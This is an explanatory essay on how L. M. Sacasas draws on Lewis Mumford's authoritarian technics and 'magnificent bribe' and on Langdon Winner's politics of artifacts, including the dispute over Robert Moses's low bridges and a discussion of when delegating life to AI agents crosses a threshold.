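# L. M. Sacasas on Lewis Mumford, Langdon Winner and the politics of technology

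## Who is L. M. Sacasas, and what did Mumford and Winner claim?

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology, culture and moral life, now in his newsletter *The Convivial Society* and earlier on a blog called *The Frailest Thing*. He works at the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida. The New Atlantis, which has published several of his essays, described him in 2020 as the centre's associate director, and The Hedgehog Review's *L.M. Sacasas* page lists him as executive director. He told Sam, in *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, that the newsletter's title pays homage to *Tools for Conviviality* by Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial institutions, and *The Technological Society* by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Sacasas came to Ellul, Hannah Arendt and Lewis Mumford during his theological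 education, when he wanted to know why people so often fail to live by the beliefs they profess. He usually writes short essays built around quotations from such authors. He prefers raising questions to answering them, and he counts it a success when a reader buys a book he has quoted. He also told Sam that he is a moderate person drawn to far more radical thinkers, so he sometimes quotes claims he would not make himself.

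Sacasas draws much of the political side of his thinking from two Americans, the historian of cities and machines Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) and the political theorist Langdon Winner (born 1944). He uses both to argue against technological neutrality, the view that a technology is neither good nor bad and that only its use matters. Mumford and Winner held that a technical system can itself bring an arrangement of power, before anyone decides what to do with it. Mumford argued this from five thousand years of history, and Winner from a handful of cases.

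### Mumford's two kinds of technics

Mumford's *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), an eight-page essay in *Technology and Culture*, begins by defining democracy. Its central principle is that what all people share comes before anything an organisation, institution or group may claim for itself. Experts and managers still have a role, but only by permission of the whole community. Mumford groups related practices around this principle, including communal self-government, free communication between equals, open access to common knowledge and protection against arbitrary outside control. All of them presuppose people who direct their own lives, which is what he means by "life cannot be delegated".

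These practices come most easily to small groups whose members meet face to face. Large groups need a more abstract kind of association, which Mumford thinks makes democracy harder. A centralised organisation is most mechanically efficient when the people who work in it have no mind or purpose of their own, so anyone who runs it for efficiency has a standing reason to remove the self-direction that democracy depends on.

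Mumford then sees the same conflict in technics, his word for tools and machines together with the skills, habits and organisation that go with them. He argues that two kinds have existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. Democratic technics is small-scale production that rests mainly on human skill and animal energy. It can use machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer actively directs the work. It could never achieve very much at once, but it adapted well and recovered quickly from disaster because it was widespread and made modest demands. It also survived under despots. Mumford writes that no royal mace or slave-driver's whip left its mark on the textiles of Damascus or the pottery of fifth-century Athens.

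Authoritarian technics is younger, and Mumford dates it to about the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined technical invention and scientific observation with centralised political control. They used forced labour and slavery to assemble what he calls "complex human machines", which were work armies, military armies and bureaucracies made up of specialised, replaceable human parts. These machines delivered thousands of horsepower before people harnessed horses. They also produced the first economy of controlled abundance, with harvests large enough to feed cities and free a trained minority for religion, science, administration and war.

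Mumford later called the human machine the "megamachine" in *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970. He meant a mass of people whom a ruler organises to work as the parts of one machine, and his model was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. Because he used the term for the organisation of people, a megamachine can exist with very little hardware, and a modern one can add hardware without changing its basic form.

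The ancient version was powerful but unstable, above all because its parts were people, who could disobey. Farming villages resisted it, and even Rome left them a good deal of local autonomy once it had collected its taxes. Agriculture took up some 90 per cent of the population's labour, which largely confined mass technics to the cities. A missing link in the chain of command could bring the whole system down, and the myth of divine kingship that held it together bred suspicion and paranoia.

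Mumford bases his account of the modern age on that last weakness. He argues that while Western nations were overthrowing absolute monarchs, they were rebuilding the same system in their technology, with factory discipline as strict as an army's. He calls the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age". Automation has now ended the system's dependence on workers who might not share its aims. Authority now lies in the system as a whole rather than in a visible ruler, and the managers and scientists who serve it are as trapped as everyone else. The public goes along because it receives a real share of the goods, a bargain he calls a "magnificent bribe".

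Mumford insists that he is warning "against what may happen" rather than predicting what will. He doesn't blame any particular invention, because he thinks the compulsions he describes are older than the wheel. He proposes cutting the system back until it leaves room for human alternatives, even if that lowers output. One of his examples is a city redesigned for pedestrians.

This history is very compressed. Mumford admits that the essay draws on interpretations that he and others have not yet adequately published, let alone exposed to criticism, and he illustrates his claims rather than testing them. He also defines authoritarian technics partly by centralised political control, so its link to authoritarian rule is partly true by definition. It is harder to establish whether a given piece of hardware, considered apart from the people who first organised it, pushes its users toward one kind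 of rule.

### Winner's two categories

Winner took up a similar problem sixteen years later in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* The essay appeared in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and Winner reprinted it with small changes in a 1986 book. He had already written a long study of the theme, *Autonomous Technology* (1977). On the essay's first page, he quotes Mumford's thesis as a classic statement of the idea he wants to examine. Winner defines his terms more narrowly than Mumford. By politics he means arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. By technologies he means particular pieces or systems of hardware, which leaves out much of the skill and organisation that Mumford included in technics.

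Winner rejects naive technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own inner logic and then moulds society to fit. He accepts that social and economic forces shape machines, but he denies that they explain everything. If they did, he argues, a scholar who had found the interests behind a machine would have nothing left to explain, and the machine itself would not matter. He thinks it matters in two ways.

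Winner's first group of cases is technologies whose design or introduction settles a dispute in a community. His best-known example is some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner writes that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out buses, which stood twelve feet tall. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created, but poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, could not easily get there. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which attributes the design to class bias and racial prejudice. Winner adds that Moses vetoed a rail extension to the same beach.

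Winner's second example is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, while he was fighting the iron moulders' union, McCormick installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled men could run them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more. McCormick gave the machines up after three years, by which time the union was gone. Efficiency cannot explain the purchase. A defender of neutrality might still answer that McCormick put a neutral machine to a hostile use, since nothing in Winner's account suggests that anyone designed it to break a union. Winner replies that the machine's ordinary use was to make castings, and that talking only about tools and their uses leaves out what the machine's mere presence did to the workforce.

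In both stories someone intends harm, but Winner says his argument does not depend on that. For generations, people built buses, buildings and pavements that disabled people could not use, mostly out of neglect, and this shut disabled people out of public life. His most detailed example of harm without intent is the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand-picking, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

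Winner takes these figures from the sociologists William Friedland and Amy Barton, who found that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. He blames a long pattern in which public agricultural research favoured large growers, so that some people "were bound to receive a better hand than others". He compares the number of growers before and after the machine was introduced, but does not separate its effect on the decline from that of other changes in Californian farming. The machine's price is, however, a plausible mechanism by which it could have reduced the number of growers.

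Winner concludes from these cases that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Investment, equipment and habit then fix the early choices, and the original flexibility is soon gone for practical purposes. He therefore compares technical innovations to laws or the founding of a state, and thinks they deserve the same public scrutiny, covering the details of design as well as the decision to go ahead. The historian David Noble, for instance, compared two automatic machine-tool systems with similar components and found that the choice between them affected the balance of power between managers and workers on the shop floor.

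All these technologies could have taken another form. The remaining cases are what Winner calls inherently political technologies, where to choose the thing is to choose a form of political life along with it. He finds the idea in Friedrich Engels, who argued against the anarchists in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution. Winner then separates two claims that writers on the subject tend to run together:

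- A technology *requires* certain social conditions if it cannot operate without them, in the way that a car cannot move without wheels. The necessity is practical, not logical.
- A technology is *strongly compatible* with certain social conditions if it fits them well but could also work under others.

He adds that the conditions may be internal to the technical system, such as discipline inside a factory, or external to it, in the surrounding society. Engels's argument about the mill concerns internal conditions and leaves the question of external ones open.

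The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement. As long as the bomb exists, its custodians need a centralised, rigid chain of command closed to unpredictable influences, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. This requirement applies within the organisation that manages the bomb, and Winner says democracies have to keep the habits of that command from spreading into the rest of public life.

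Advocates of solar power, by contrast, claimed only that it suits a democratic society, not that it requires one. They reasoned that local people can understand and manage small, scattered installations. Winner is cautious even about this weaker claim, because he expects the social results to depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people build around it.

Winner is much firmer about nuclear power. He argues that if uranium ran short and reactors switched to recycled plutonium, the danger of theft would lead to background checks, covert surveillance, wiretapping and perhaps emergency measures under martial law. He relies on a 1975 law article by Russell Ayres, who predicted pressure to weaken the courts' and legislatures' checks on the executive. This forecast concerns the society outside the power plant, so it is harder to establish than the point about the bomb. Winner grants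 that nothing is required "in an absolute sense" in a world that people build and maintain. France has since used recycled plutonium as reactor fuel for decades and has remained a democracy, so the claim that this fuel requires an authoritarian state looks too strong. A weaker claim, that it makes secrecy and policing easier to justify, is more defensible.

Most large systems fall somewhere in between. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways could not run safely without a hierarchy of salaried managers. Winner accepts that such systems are highly compatible with central control, but he leaves open whether they require it, and mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples. He thinks evidence alone will not settle the matter, because somebody has to weigh smooth running against other goods, such as workers' right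 to share in decisions. He worries that this weighing seldom takes place. When people raise liberty or equality, others reply that this is "no way to run a railroad", and the discussion ends.

### The dispute over the Moses bridges

The bridges became by far the most famous of these cases, but they are also the least well supported. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges went back to Caro's biography and found that the story rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. According to Caro, Moses had told Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving and measured one with a yardstick. Koppelman told Caro about it almost half a century after Moses began building. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the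 motive attributed to Moses.

He also offered a more mundane explanation for the low bridges. American parkways generally barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, and he knew of only one exception in that period, a road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers told him that higher bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. Black New Yorkers could also reach the island's beaches without using the parkways. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways, and Moses later built an expressway alongside them. Jones Beach still stayed white, which suggests that something other than the bridges was keeping them away. In 1951 Moses himself blamed the 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

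The general ban explains why the low bridges kept no permitted traffic off the parkways, but it does not show that Moses lacked the motive, and Shapiro was a direct witness, though his testimony came late. A ban on buses also shut out people without cars, and a later government can repeal a ban far more cheaply than it can raise two hundred bridges. The existence of other routes is a stronger objection, because it casts doubt on the effect of the bridges, whatever Moses wanted. Joerges himself calls Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" and thinks he did worse elsewhere.

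Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, two British sociologists, replied in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science* and printed a bus timetable at the end of their article. According to Berry (2015), in a discussion on a mailing list for historians of computing, they had talked to the editor about publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". A recent timetable cannot show what buses did in the 1930s, and Woolgar and Cooper did not want to close the case. According to *Scams Cannot be Busted* (Joerges 1999), they called the story "a form of urban legend" that no amount of research will bring to an end, and said Joerges was wrong to go on arguing about what Moses intended. They also turned the example against Winner, saying he had built his own bridges to keep out the argument that the effects of a technology are always open to interpretation. Joerges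 answered that the truth of the story had never been his main concern. He argued that social scientists cannot do without parables and should therefore handle them with care in teaching, and he doubted Winner's claim about technical objects in general.

If the story is false, Winner loses his most vivid example of a designer who built a social purpose into concrete, but little else. In the discussion that Berry joined, the historian James Sumner remarked that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of the essay and that he had always found the nuclear argument stronger. The example of McCormick's machines rests on separate evidence. The examples of the tomato harvester and the inaccessible buildings never depended on anybody's intentions, and Joerges concedes in a footnote that Winner thought such cases more important. None of the reasoning about requirement and compatibility refers to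 Moses.

Joerges's broader objection is that the power of a built thing lies in the rules about who may use it and in the people with authority to speak for it, and only rarely and trivially in its physical form. This fits the parkways well, since a ban was the main thing keeping buses off them. It fits the harvester less well, because no rule stopped small growers from buying one, and its size and price were enough to exclude them. It fits the bomb worst of all. Joerges says he could show similar failures of control for almost any building, but admits in a note that he finds it "peculiarly difficult" to give specific examples.

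## How does Sacasas use Mumford?

Sacasas draws mainly on two parts of Mumford's 1964 essay, the passage on the magnificent bribe and the sentence "life cannot be delegated". He uses the first to describe how people came to accept large technical systems, and offers the second as a guide to what they should keep doing for themselves.

### The magnificent bribe

Mumford's history leads him to ask why citizens of modern democracies go along with a system he considers as authoritarian as the ancient one, though hardly anyone has to force them. His answer is that modern technics has kept one democratic principle, that every member of society should have a share in its goods. He thinks this gives the system a hold over people that threatens every other part of democracy.

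Under the bargain, each person may claim food, housing, fast transport, instant communication, medical care, entertainment and education, in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before. In return, people must ask for nothing that the system does not provide, and must take everything it offers, in the amounts that suit the system rather than themselves. Mumford adds that they cannot change their minds later: "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

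The duty to take everything is the stranger of the two conditions, because it rules out living simply. Mumford writes later in *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, that the two unforgivable sins in such a society are "continence and selectivity". The historian of technology Zachary Loeb quotes this passage in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*.

This would explain why people consent without being forced. Someone who gets a car and a hospital bed has a reason to defend the arrangement, while a ruler who seizes grain gives farmers a reason to resist. Mumford also distinguishes between receiving what a system produces and having a say in decisions about it. A few people can keep control even when goods are spread widely, so rising living standards are not evidence that power has spread too.

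Sacasas posted Mumford's two paragraphs on the bribe on his blog on 17 May 2018, under the title *The Magnificent Bribe*, and added no comment. When he announced a series of extracts from the "tech critical canon" on The Frailest Thing, he said he would usually let them stand alone. The post shows that he thought the passage worth reading, but not how much of it he accepted.

Sacasas committed himself further in December 2024, in *Life Cannot Be Delegated*, his last newsletter of the year. He reprints the terms of the bribe and says we can learn more about the present from them than from "a thousand takes" in today's timelines. He is "tempted to say" that what Mumford warned of has come perilously close to reality. He also sees an insight into human desire in the passage, but puts off explaining it. So he endorses Mumford's diagnosis without adding any evidence, and uses it to introduce the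 sentence he most wants to discuss.

### What "life cannot be delegated" means

Sacasas begins with the word "life", by which he takes Mumford to mean a full and whole life with meaning, purpose and personal integrity, rather than mere existence. Delegation then means handing one's own involvement in such a life to a device or system. Sacasas also counts escaping into technological distraction instead of getting involved as delegation. This stretches the ordinary sense of the term, since someone who watches videos all evening has not given anyone else a task.

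Sacasas argues that a full life can't be delegated because it inherently requires the whole person to be involved. This is partly true by definition, but it identifies a real difference between activities. People can have a restaurant make their dinner, but they can't have someone else learn to cook for them. It is harder to tell which other activities are like learning to cook and which are like getting dinner. Sacasas advises being especially cautious about delegating anything through which people express care, cultivate skill, relate to one another, make moral judgements or take responsibility for what they do.

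Sacasas rejects the idea that people can separate their chores from these better things, handing over the chores to keep their energy for the rest. He quotes the American poet Gary Snyder, who wrote that herding children into a car pool is as hard as chanting sutras on a cold morning. Snyder thought that changing the filter and washing the dishes were part of the spiritual path rather than obstacles to it. Sacasas likewise thinks that everyday work may be where people learn skill and show care. If any chore might matter like this, though, readers need a way to decide which ones they can safely give up.

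He turns for this to Ivan Illich's idea of a threshold, the scale or intensity past which a tool or institution defeats its own purpose. Illich thought the same tool could be useful up to some point, then counterproductive and eventually destructive, so he didn't sort technologies into good and bad ones. Sacasas asks where the thresholds of delegation lie, past which what remains is no longer a full life.

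His conversation with Sam includes an example of how someone might cross such a threshold without noticing. Satellite navigation makes each trip easier, but a driver who uses it for every trip may end up unable to cross their own town without it. Using a map and compass takes more effort but teaches a skill. The harm from satellite navigation builds up over many trips, so a driver who judged each trip separately would never see a reason to stop using it.

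Sacasas changes Illich's idea when he applies it to a person's life. In the same conversation he cites Illich's complaint that people who equate learning with schooling become less able to learn. Schools exist to help people learn, so this would be a failure by their own standard, and researchers could in principle look for it. But the standard for delegation is a full life, and people disagree about what that is.

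Sacasas doesn't give this example, but suppose a man's elderly father is ill and lives alone in another city. The man has an AI agent book his father's appointments and renew the prescriptions, and he spends the hours this saves on the phone with his father. Later he also has the agent write his weekly messages to his father, and eventually it answers his father's replies and sends the son a summary. His father gets longer messages than before, but the son no longer thinks about what to tell him and knows how he is only from the summary. Handing over the paperwork was on the safe side of the threshold because it left the son more able to care for his father, but handing over the messages crossed it because writing them was one of the ways he cared.

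The line could easily fall elsewhere in another family. If a father and son talked only on the drive to the clinic, the son may already have crossed it by hiring a driver. But a son with severe dyslexia might need an agent's help to write to his father at all.

Sacasas expects this kind of variation. He calls these matters of practical wisdom, meaning judgement about what to do in particular circumstances, and says that no one can write a list of rules for everybody. He suspects that the wish for such a list is a symptom of the problem. He is similarly cautious about AI agents, programs built on large language models that companies said would streamline work and simplify life. He responds "Perhaps" and says he does not want to rule out that they will. In a harsher footnote to that remark, he recommends an analysis by the critic Rob Horning, who calls generative AI "the quintessence of incuriosity".

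He ends the essay with a companion principle, "To live is to be implicated". He takes the language of implication from Steven Garber, a religious writer on work and vocation, who urges people to live in a way that implicates them, for love's sake, in how the world is and ought to be. The principle extends the advice about delegation, since the son who lets an agent write to his father misses an experience and also no longer takes responsibility for what his father hears from him.

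### From democratic institutions to practical wisdom

Mumford's purpose was more political. He first writes that life cannot be delegated when he concludes his definition of democracy, just after arguing that personality, once attributed only to kings, belongs to everyone. In that context, delegating one's life means letting somebody else govern it. When he repeats the sentence near the end of the essay, he is urging people "concerned with maintaining democratic institutions" to include technology in their efforts. Sacasas quotes this second passage in full but says almost nothing about institutions in his commentary on it.

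Mumford also discusses the personal side. He describes the best life as one of ever greater self-direction, while admitting that this is disputed, and he wants people to spend their leisure on skilled work. He also tells the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who barely survived a fault in his capsule's automatic controls by taking manual control. But Mumford's main remedy is to move authority away from "the mechanical collective" to persons and self-governing groups. He wants society to ask what is good for people before it asks what is good for General Motors, IBM or the Pentagon.

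Mumford proposed redesigning the city, which nobody can do by setting limits in their own life. A woman who decides to walk to work still needs pavements and a job within reach. If each person is to find their own threshold, it is easy to overlook who decided which options they would have.

Sacasas's advice to choose carefully is also hard to reconcile with Mumford's account of the bribe, in which no choice remains once people have opted for the system. If Mumford is right, the advice comes too late for those people, and if they can still choose, he exaggerated. Sacasas doesn't discuss this problem in the 2024 essay. Mumford's *Technics and Civilization* (1934), an extract from which Sacasas once posted on The Frailest Thing, would support the advice better. Mumford says there that choice appears in "small increments and moment-to-moment decisions" as well as in dramatic struggles, and that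 the machine itself "makes no demands". Mumford was more hopeful then. By 1959, as Loeb notes, he was calling the book "something of a museum piece".

Sacasas could reply that he never meant people to decide alone. Even in the 2024 essay he wants them to think for themselves "and in conversation with each other". He told Sam that a household can do a few things to limit technology and that people working together in small communities can do more. His model is the Amish, who decide as a community whether to adopt a tool because they expect it to change the whole community, much as a new species changes an ecosystem. He also follows Illich in wanting people to be independent so that they can depend on one another. People who keep their skills can help their neighbours. In his example, someone borrows a drill from across the street and gets the owner's help as well.

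Sacasas could also reply that self-government needs people who can still judge and act for themselves. Mumford thought so too. A universal rulebook for delegation would relieve people of the judgement that Sacasas wants them to practise.

These replies answer the charge of individualism fairly well, but they address the loss of Mumford's politics less well. The Amish can limit a tool because their communities have authority and their members agree to follow it, and Sacasas concedes that most people have neither advantage. Neighbours who share a drill may buy less from the hardware shop, but they gain no say over a telephone network or the software an employer requires.

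### From bribe to blackmail

Loeb accepts that a bribe can explain why people take up something new, but he thinks the bribe has changed since Mumford's day. Once almost everyone has a smartphone or a social media account, and knows what is wrong with it, the promise of benefits matters less. People now stay because they fear what they would lose by leaving, which Loeb calls "megatechnic blackmail". Sacasas recommends Loeb's discussion of Mumford's 1964 essay in a footnote but does not mention this argument.

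His evidence comes mostly from studies of social media. José van Dijck, who wrote a critical history of social media, concluded that opting out was hardly an option because "the norm is stronger than the law". After studying people who refused to use Facebook, Laura Portwood-Stacer described refusal as a privilege. Young people told Sherry Turkle that smartphones had brought the fear of missing out into their friendships. Loeb adds that this fear protects the largest companies, since a new network cannot easily attract people who would lose their contacts by moving.

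This is a convincing account of why people stay on a network they dislike. The name "blackmail" is less convincing, because no one has to make a threat when everyone's friends are already there. The break with Mumford is also smaller than the change of name suggests. Mumford had already said that the bargain removes further choice, and Loeb himself quotes him writing in 1970 that society treats independence from the system as "a form of sabotage".

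Sacasas came close to Loeb's position in June 2026. In *Do Not Resign From Life* he writes that people are increasingly "invited" to outsource activities that give them satisfaction and purpose, but in a footnote he calls "invited" a euphemism. In some cases, he says, others actively pressure or frankly coerce people into delegating life and work to machines that supposedly threaten to replace them. The message is sometimes a promise of more time and leisure, and sometimes a harsher warning that those who refuse will fall behind into a "permanent underclass".

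The promise resembles Mumford's bribe and the warning resembles Loeb's blackmail, although Sacasas names neither writer in the footnote. Loeb expects the bribe to come first and the fear to follow once people depend on a product, but Sacasas describes people who hear the threat while the product is still new. He had given examples the year before in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, which reported that Ohio State University was mandating the use of AI and that Purdue University was making "AI competency" a graduation requirement. A student in that position can't set a personal threshold without risking a degree. The same essay acknowledges that agency and responsibility are unequally distributed, which gives Sacasas the start of a more political answer than he offered in 2024.

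### Are the goods a bribe at all?

A defender of modern technology could object that its goods are real and that people choose them freely. Mumford anticipates the first point by asking, "Is this not a fair bargain?" He replies that he does not want to belittle the products, which a self-regulating economy would put to good use, but he objects to accepting the whole system without considering its disadvantages. Writing at the height of the Cold War, he feared that a system outside effective human direction might poison people in order to feed them, or exterminate them in the name of national security.

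Loeb expands on this answer in *The Magnificent Bribe*, a later essay in Real Life. In 1970 Mumford listed refrigerators, cars, planes, telephones, television sets, washing machines and computers among the bribes of his time. He said that nobody should reject such things out of hand, and he used several of them himself, but he objected to the deal that came with them. Loeb stresses that luxuries often become necessities.

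This also helps answer the claim about free choice. Suppose each family in a town buys a car for good reasons. Shops then move to the edge of town and the bus company cuts its service, until even a family that would rather not own a car needs one. The families all bought their cars freely without ever agreeing to the town that resulted. A defender of the claim can still answer that most residents prefer the new town, and with some goods, such as medical care, few people would probably want the old conditions back.

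Mumford has no good way to settle that disagreement, because he can treat contentment as a sign that the bribe has worked. Supporting the charge of bribery requires evidence that people lost alternatives or a say in decisions when they accepted the goods. Loeb's examples from social media provide some. Mumford's claim that no choice at all remains goes well beyond those examples, since some people do leave Facebook, even if they lose something by leaving.

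### The missing megamachine

Sacasas makes very little use of Mumford's idea of the megamachine. In the 2024 essay he comes closest in a footnote, where he quotes the passage about modern pyramid builders and says only that it "remains timely". His 2022 essay *The Myth of the Machine* shares its title with Mumford's two volumes, but he says he uses the phrase independently of Mumford's argument. Loeb, by contrast, applies the concept directly to computing and treats Google, Facebook and Amazon as parts of a larger megamachine.

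Sacasas therefore keeps Mumford's explanation of why people consent and mostly leaves out his account of how rulers organise and command them. The bribe can explain why millions of people accept a system that someone else controls, but it can't show who controls that system or whether their power is growing.

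## What does Sacasas take from Winner?

Sacasas takes two questions from Winner, one about devices and one about government. He turns the first, "Do artifacts have politics?", into a question about character and conduct. The second, "What governs?", comes from Winner's 1977 book and shifts attention from the people in charge to the systems they run.

### From politics to ethics

Sacasas published *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?* on The Frailest Thing on 29 November 2014. He was responding to Om Malik, the founder of the technology site Gigaom, who had written that people in the industry don't understand the moral side of their work and that it was time to add a moral dimension to products. Sacasas answered that every technology already has a moral dimension.

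Sacasas thinks it is fair to ask whether a hammer's owner builds a house with it or hits someone over the head, which is the only moral question on the neutral view. He also asks how holding a hammer changes what a person notices and feels, and then lists 41 questions to put to any technology. Many are about the user, such as what sort of person the technology will make of them and which habits it will instil. Others are about burdens on other people, other creatures and the earth, and whether those who bear the risks have consented. One, which he posed ten years before his essay on delegation, is whether the technology outsources "morally essential" responsibilities.

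He also asks whether a technology arouses anxiety, and a later post on The Frailest Thing gives an example. The novelist Karen Russell had a baby monitor that streamed video to her phone, and she described feeling a stab of surprise whenever the app showed an empty crib. Sacasas concludes that parents monitor to relieve anxiety, but monitoring makes them more anxious. Someone who asked only about use would find nothing to discuss, since Russell used the monitor as its makers intended and for a good reason.

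One reader commented that people often can't answer such questions until they have lived with a device for some time. This is a problem because Winner thought people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, which is when they know least about its effects. When Sacasas reissued the list in The Convivial Society, he said it was neither exhaustive nor uniquely profound.

The list also covers power less than its debt to Winner might suggest. In *Technology ethics assessment*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that such lists have generally neglected political effects, and he offers a longer one with a group of questions on power. Sacasas does ask at whose expense a technology empowers its user, and whether the systems behind it are just. A Californian grower who asked those questions about the tomato harvester would soon have thought of the farm workers. But none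 of the 41 questions is about who owns a technology or who decided how to design it.

### Do artifacts have ethics, or only ethical implications?

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, linked to the list on 17 December 2022. In *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?*, Downes (2022) objected that artifacts cannot have ethics, though they can have ethical implications, which he illustrated with two of Sacasas's questions.

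The difference hardly matters for the list, because none of the questions depends on a hammer having values. It matters more when something goes wrong. If an artifact only has implications, people remain responsible, but if it has ethics, some of the blame might seem to belong to the artifact. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reports that it has become popular among philosophers to claim that some or all artifacts can be moral agents. Brey's own term, "moral factors", is closer to Downes's wording.

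Sacasas gives a good reason to side with Downes. In *Beyond the Trolley Car*, on The Frailest Thing, he argues that people hand over moral responsibility to a self-driving car, rather than moral reasoning. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles had observed that when people and machines share the work of thinking, they also share agency. Sacasas adds that they would then have to share responsibility, and he doubts that responsibility survives being divided this way. After a crash, for example, the owner could blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer could blame the software supplier, and the supplier could blame the owner for not watching the road.

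In *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics To Technology*, also on the blog, he makes the stronger claim that contemporary technology "embodies a positive ethic", with axioms such as "faster is always better" and "efficiency is always good". Downes could translate this too, by saying that engineers, firms and customers hold these beliefs and build accordingly. But Sacasas quotes Winner's remark that "the real field is already taken", meaning that existing equipment, techniques and organisations shape how people live. An engineer who rejects the axioms still has to work with things that other people built according to them.

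In the same post, Sacasas takes up Winner's complaint that modern politics has no proper institution in which people can work out what the common good requires of technology. He agrees, but the only remedy he offers is that designers should make the moral consequences of their tools easier to see, which he says may be the best anyone can hope for at present. This is a much smaller demand than Winner's, which was that the public examine new technologies as carefully as new laws, and it leaves the initiative with the companies.

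### From "Who governs?" to "What governs?"

Sacasas sets out Winner's larger idea in *Reframing Technocracy* (2018), on The Frailest Thing. For much of the twentieth century, people used the word technocracy for a future in which scientists and engineers would rule in place of politicians. That never quite happened, but Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that a society could still be technocratic in another sense, and proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?"

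In this second sense, officials and owners keep their positions, but the technical system's requirements fix what they can do. Governing becomes recognising what large systems need and supplying it. A new energy minister, for example, may have promised to break with everything her predecessor did. But supply on the electricity grid must match demand from moment to moment, so like her predecessor and her successor, she has to keep reserve capacity, protect the transmission lines and listen to the engineers who run the control room.

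The minister can still decide who pays for the reserve, who owns it and whether it burns gas. These are political decisions, and the grid would work with many different answers. Winner's later distinction between what a technology requires and what it only favours leaves room for such choices, but the passage Sacasas quotes describes an order in which "no persons or groups rule at all" and any claim to human choice is "purely illusory". Winner presents this as a view shared by a group of writers including Mumford and Ellul, and he sets out to refine it. Sacasas adds only that the book "has aged well", so it isn't clear how much of the extreme version he accepts.

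Sacasas posted another passage from the book on The Frailest Thing as *Technology Is A License To Forget*. It helps explain how a system could govern without a ruler. Winner says people invent things in order to have them and then stop thinking about them. They want electricity without having to understand the network that supplies it, and he thinks this forgetting is the real source of their "colossal passivity". People who don't know how a system works can't propose another. Sacasas notes that he does not consider himself immune.

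Winner asks whether the system's requirements prevail "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". One could test this by comparing what very different leaders do when they face the same technology. The more alike their actions are, the more the technology explains relative to the leaders' character. Sacasas doesn't attempt such a comparison.

Recent American politics gives some reason to keep asking the older question. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) describes a White House dinner in September 2025 at which more than two dozen guests, mostly technology executives and investors, competed for President Trump's approval. The companies that promised the most investment stood to gain government contracts and lighter regulation. These were bargains between particular people, who could have made different ones. Winner might reply that any president would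 have courted the same firms, but that claim would need evidence.

### Liberal democracy as a machine

Sacasas had applied a similar idea to government the year before, in *Democracy and Technology*, on The Frailest Thing. The journalist Alexis Madrigal had just written about Facebook's role in the 2016 American election. The damage to democracy surprised many readers, but Sacasas thought it was the latest stage of a much older process.

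Sacasas describes liberal democracy as "a 'machine' for the adjudication of political differences and conflicts". He means that it is supposed to settle disputes by neutral procedure, without first deciding whose religion or idea of a good life is correct. Like any machine, he says, it works only with the right parts, in this case citizens who set aside some of their convictions, which people have never fully done.

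In his account, each failure led to more machinery. At first the procedures were supposed to help citizens deliberate. When that no longer seemed to work, leaders turned to technical expertise. He quotes President Kennedy, who told an audience at Yale in 1962 that the country's main problems now needed "technical answers, not political answers". Now that trust in experts has failed too, governments are turning to algorithms.

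Sacasas thinks that in this newest technocracy, officials use large collections of data and computing power to govern, while people with access to the same tools use them to manipulate the governed. He finds this manipulation darkly ironic because it stirs up the passions that liberal democracy was meant to keep out of politics.

Sacasas's view differs from the order without rulers in *Autonomous Technology*. He says that the human element never really leaves government and that technical illusions only hide it. He also writes that those with the means to control the new apparatus "have simply decided" to manipulate everyone else. Suppose a city uses a computer score to choose which families a fraud inspector visits. An official can tell a mother that she was selected because of her score, but somebody chose the data, set the cut-off and decided to look for fraud among poor families rather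 than among landlords. On this account, asking "What governs?" partly means asking how the people who govern stay out of sight.

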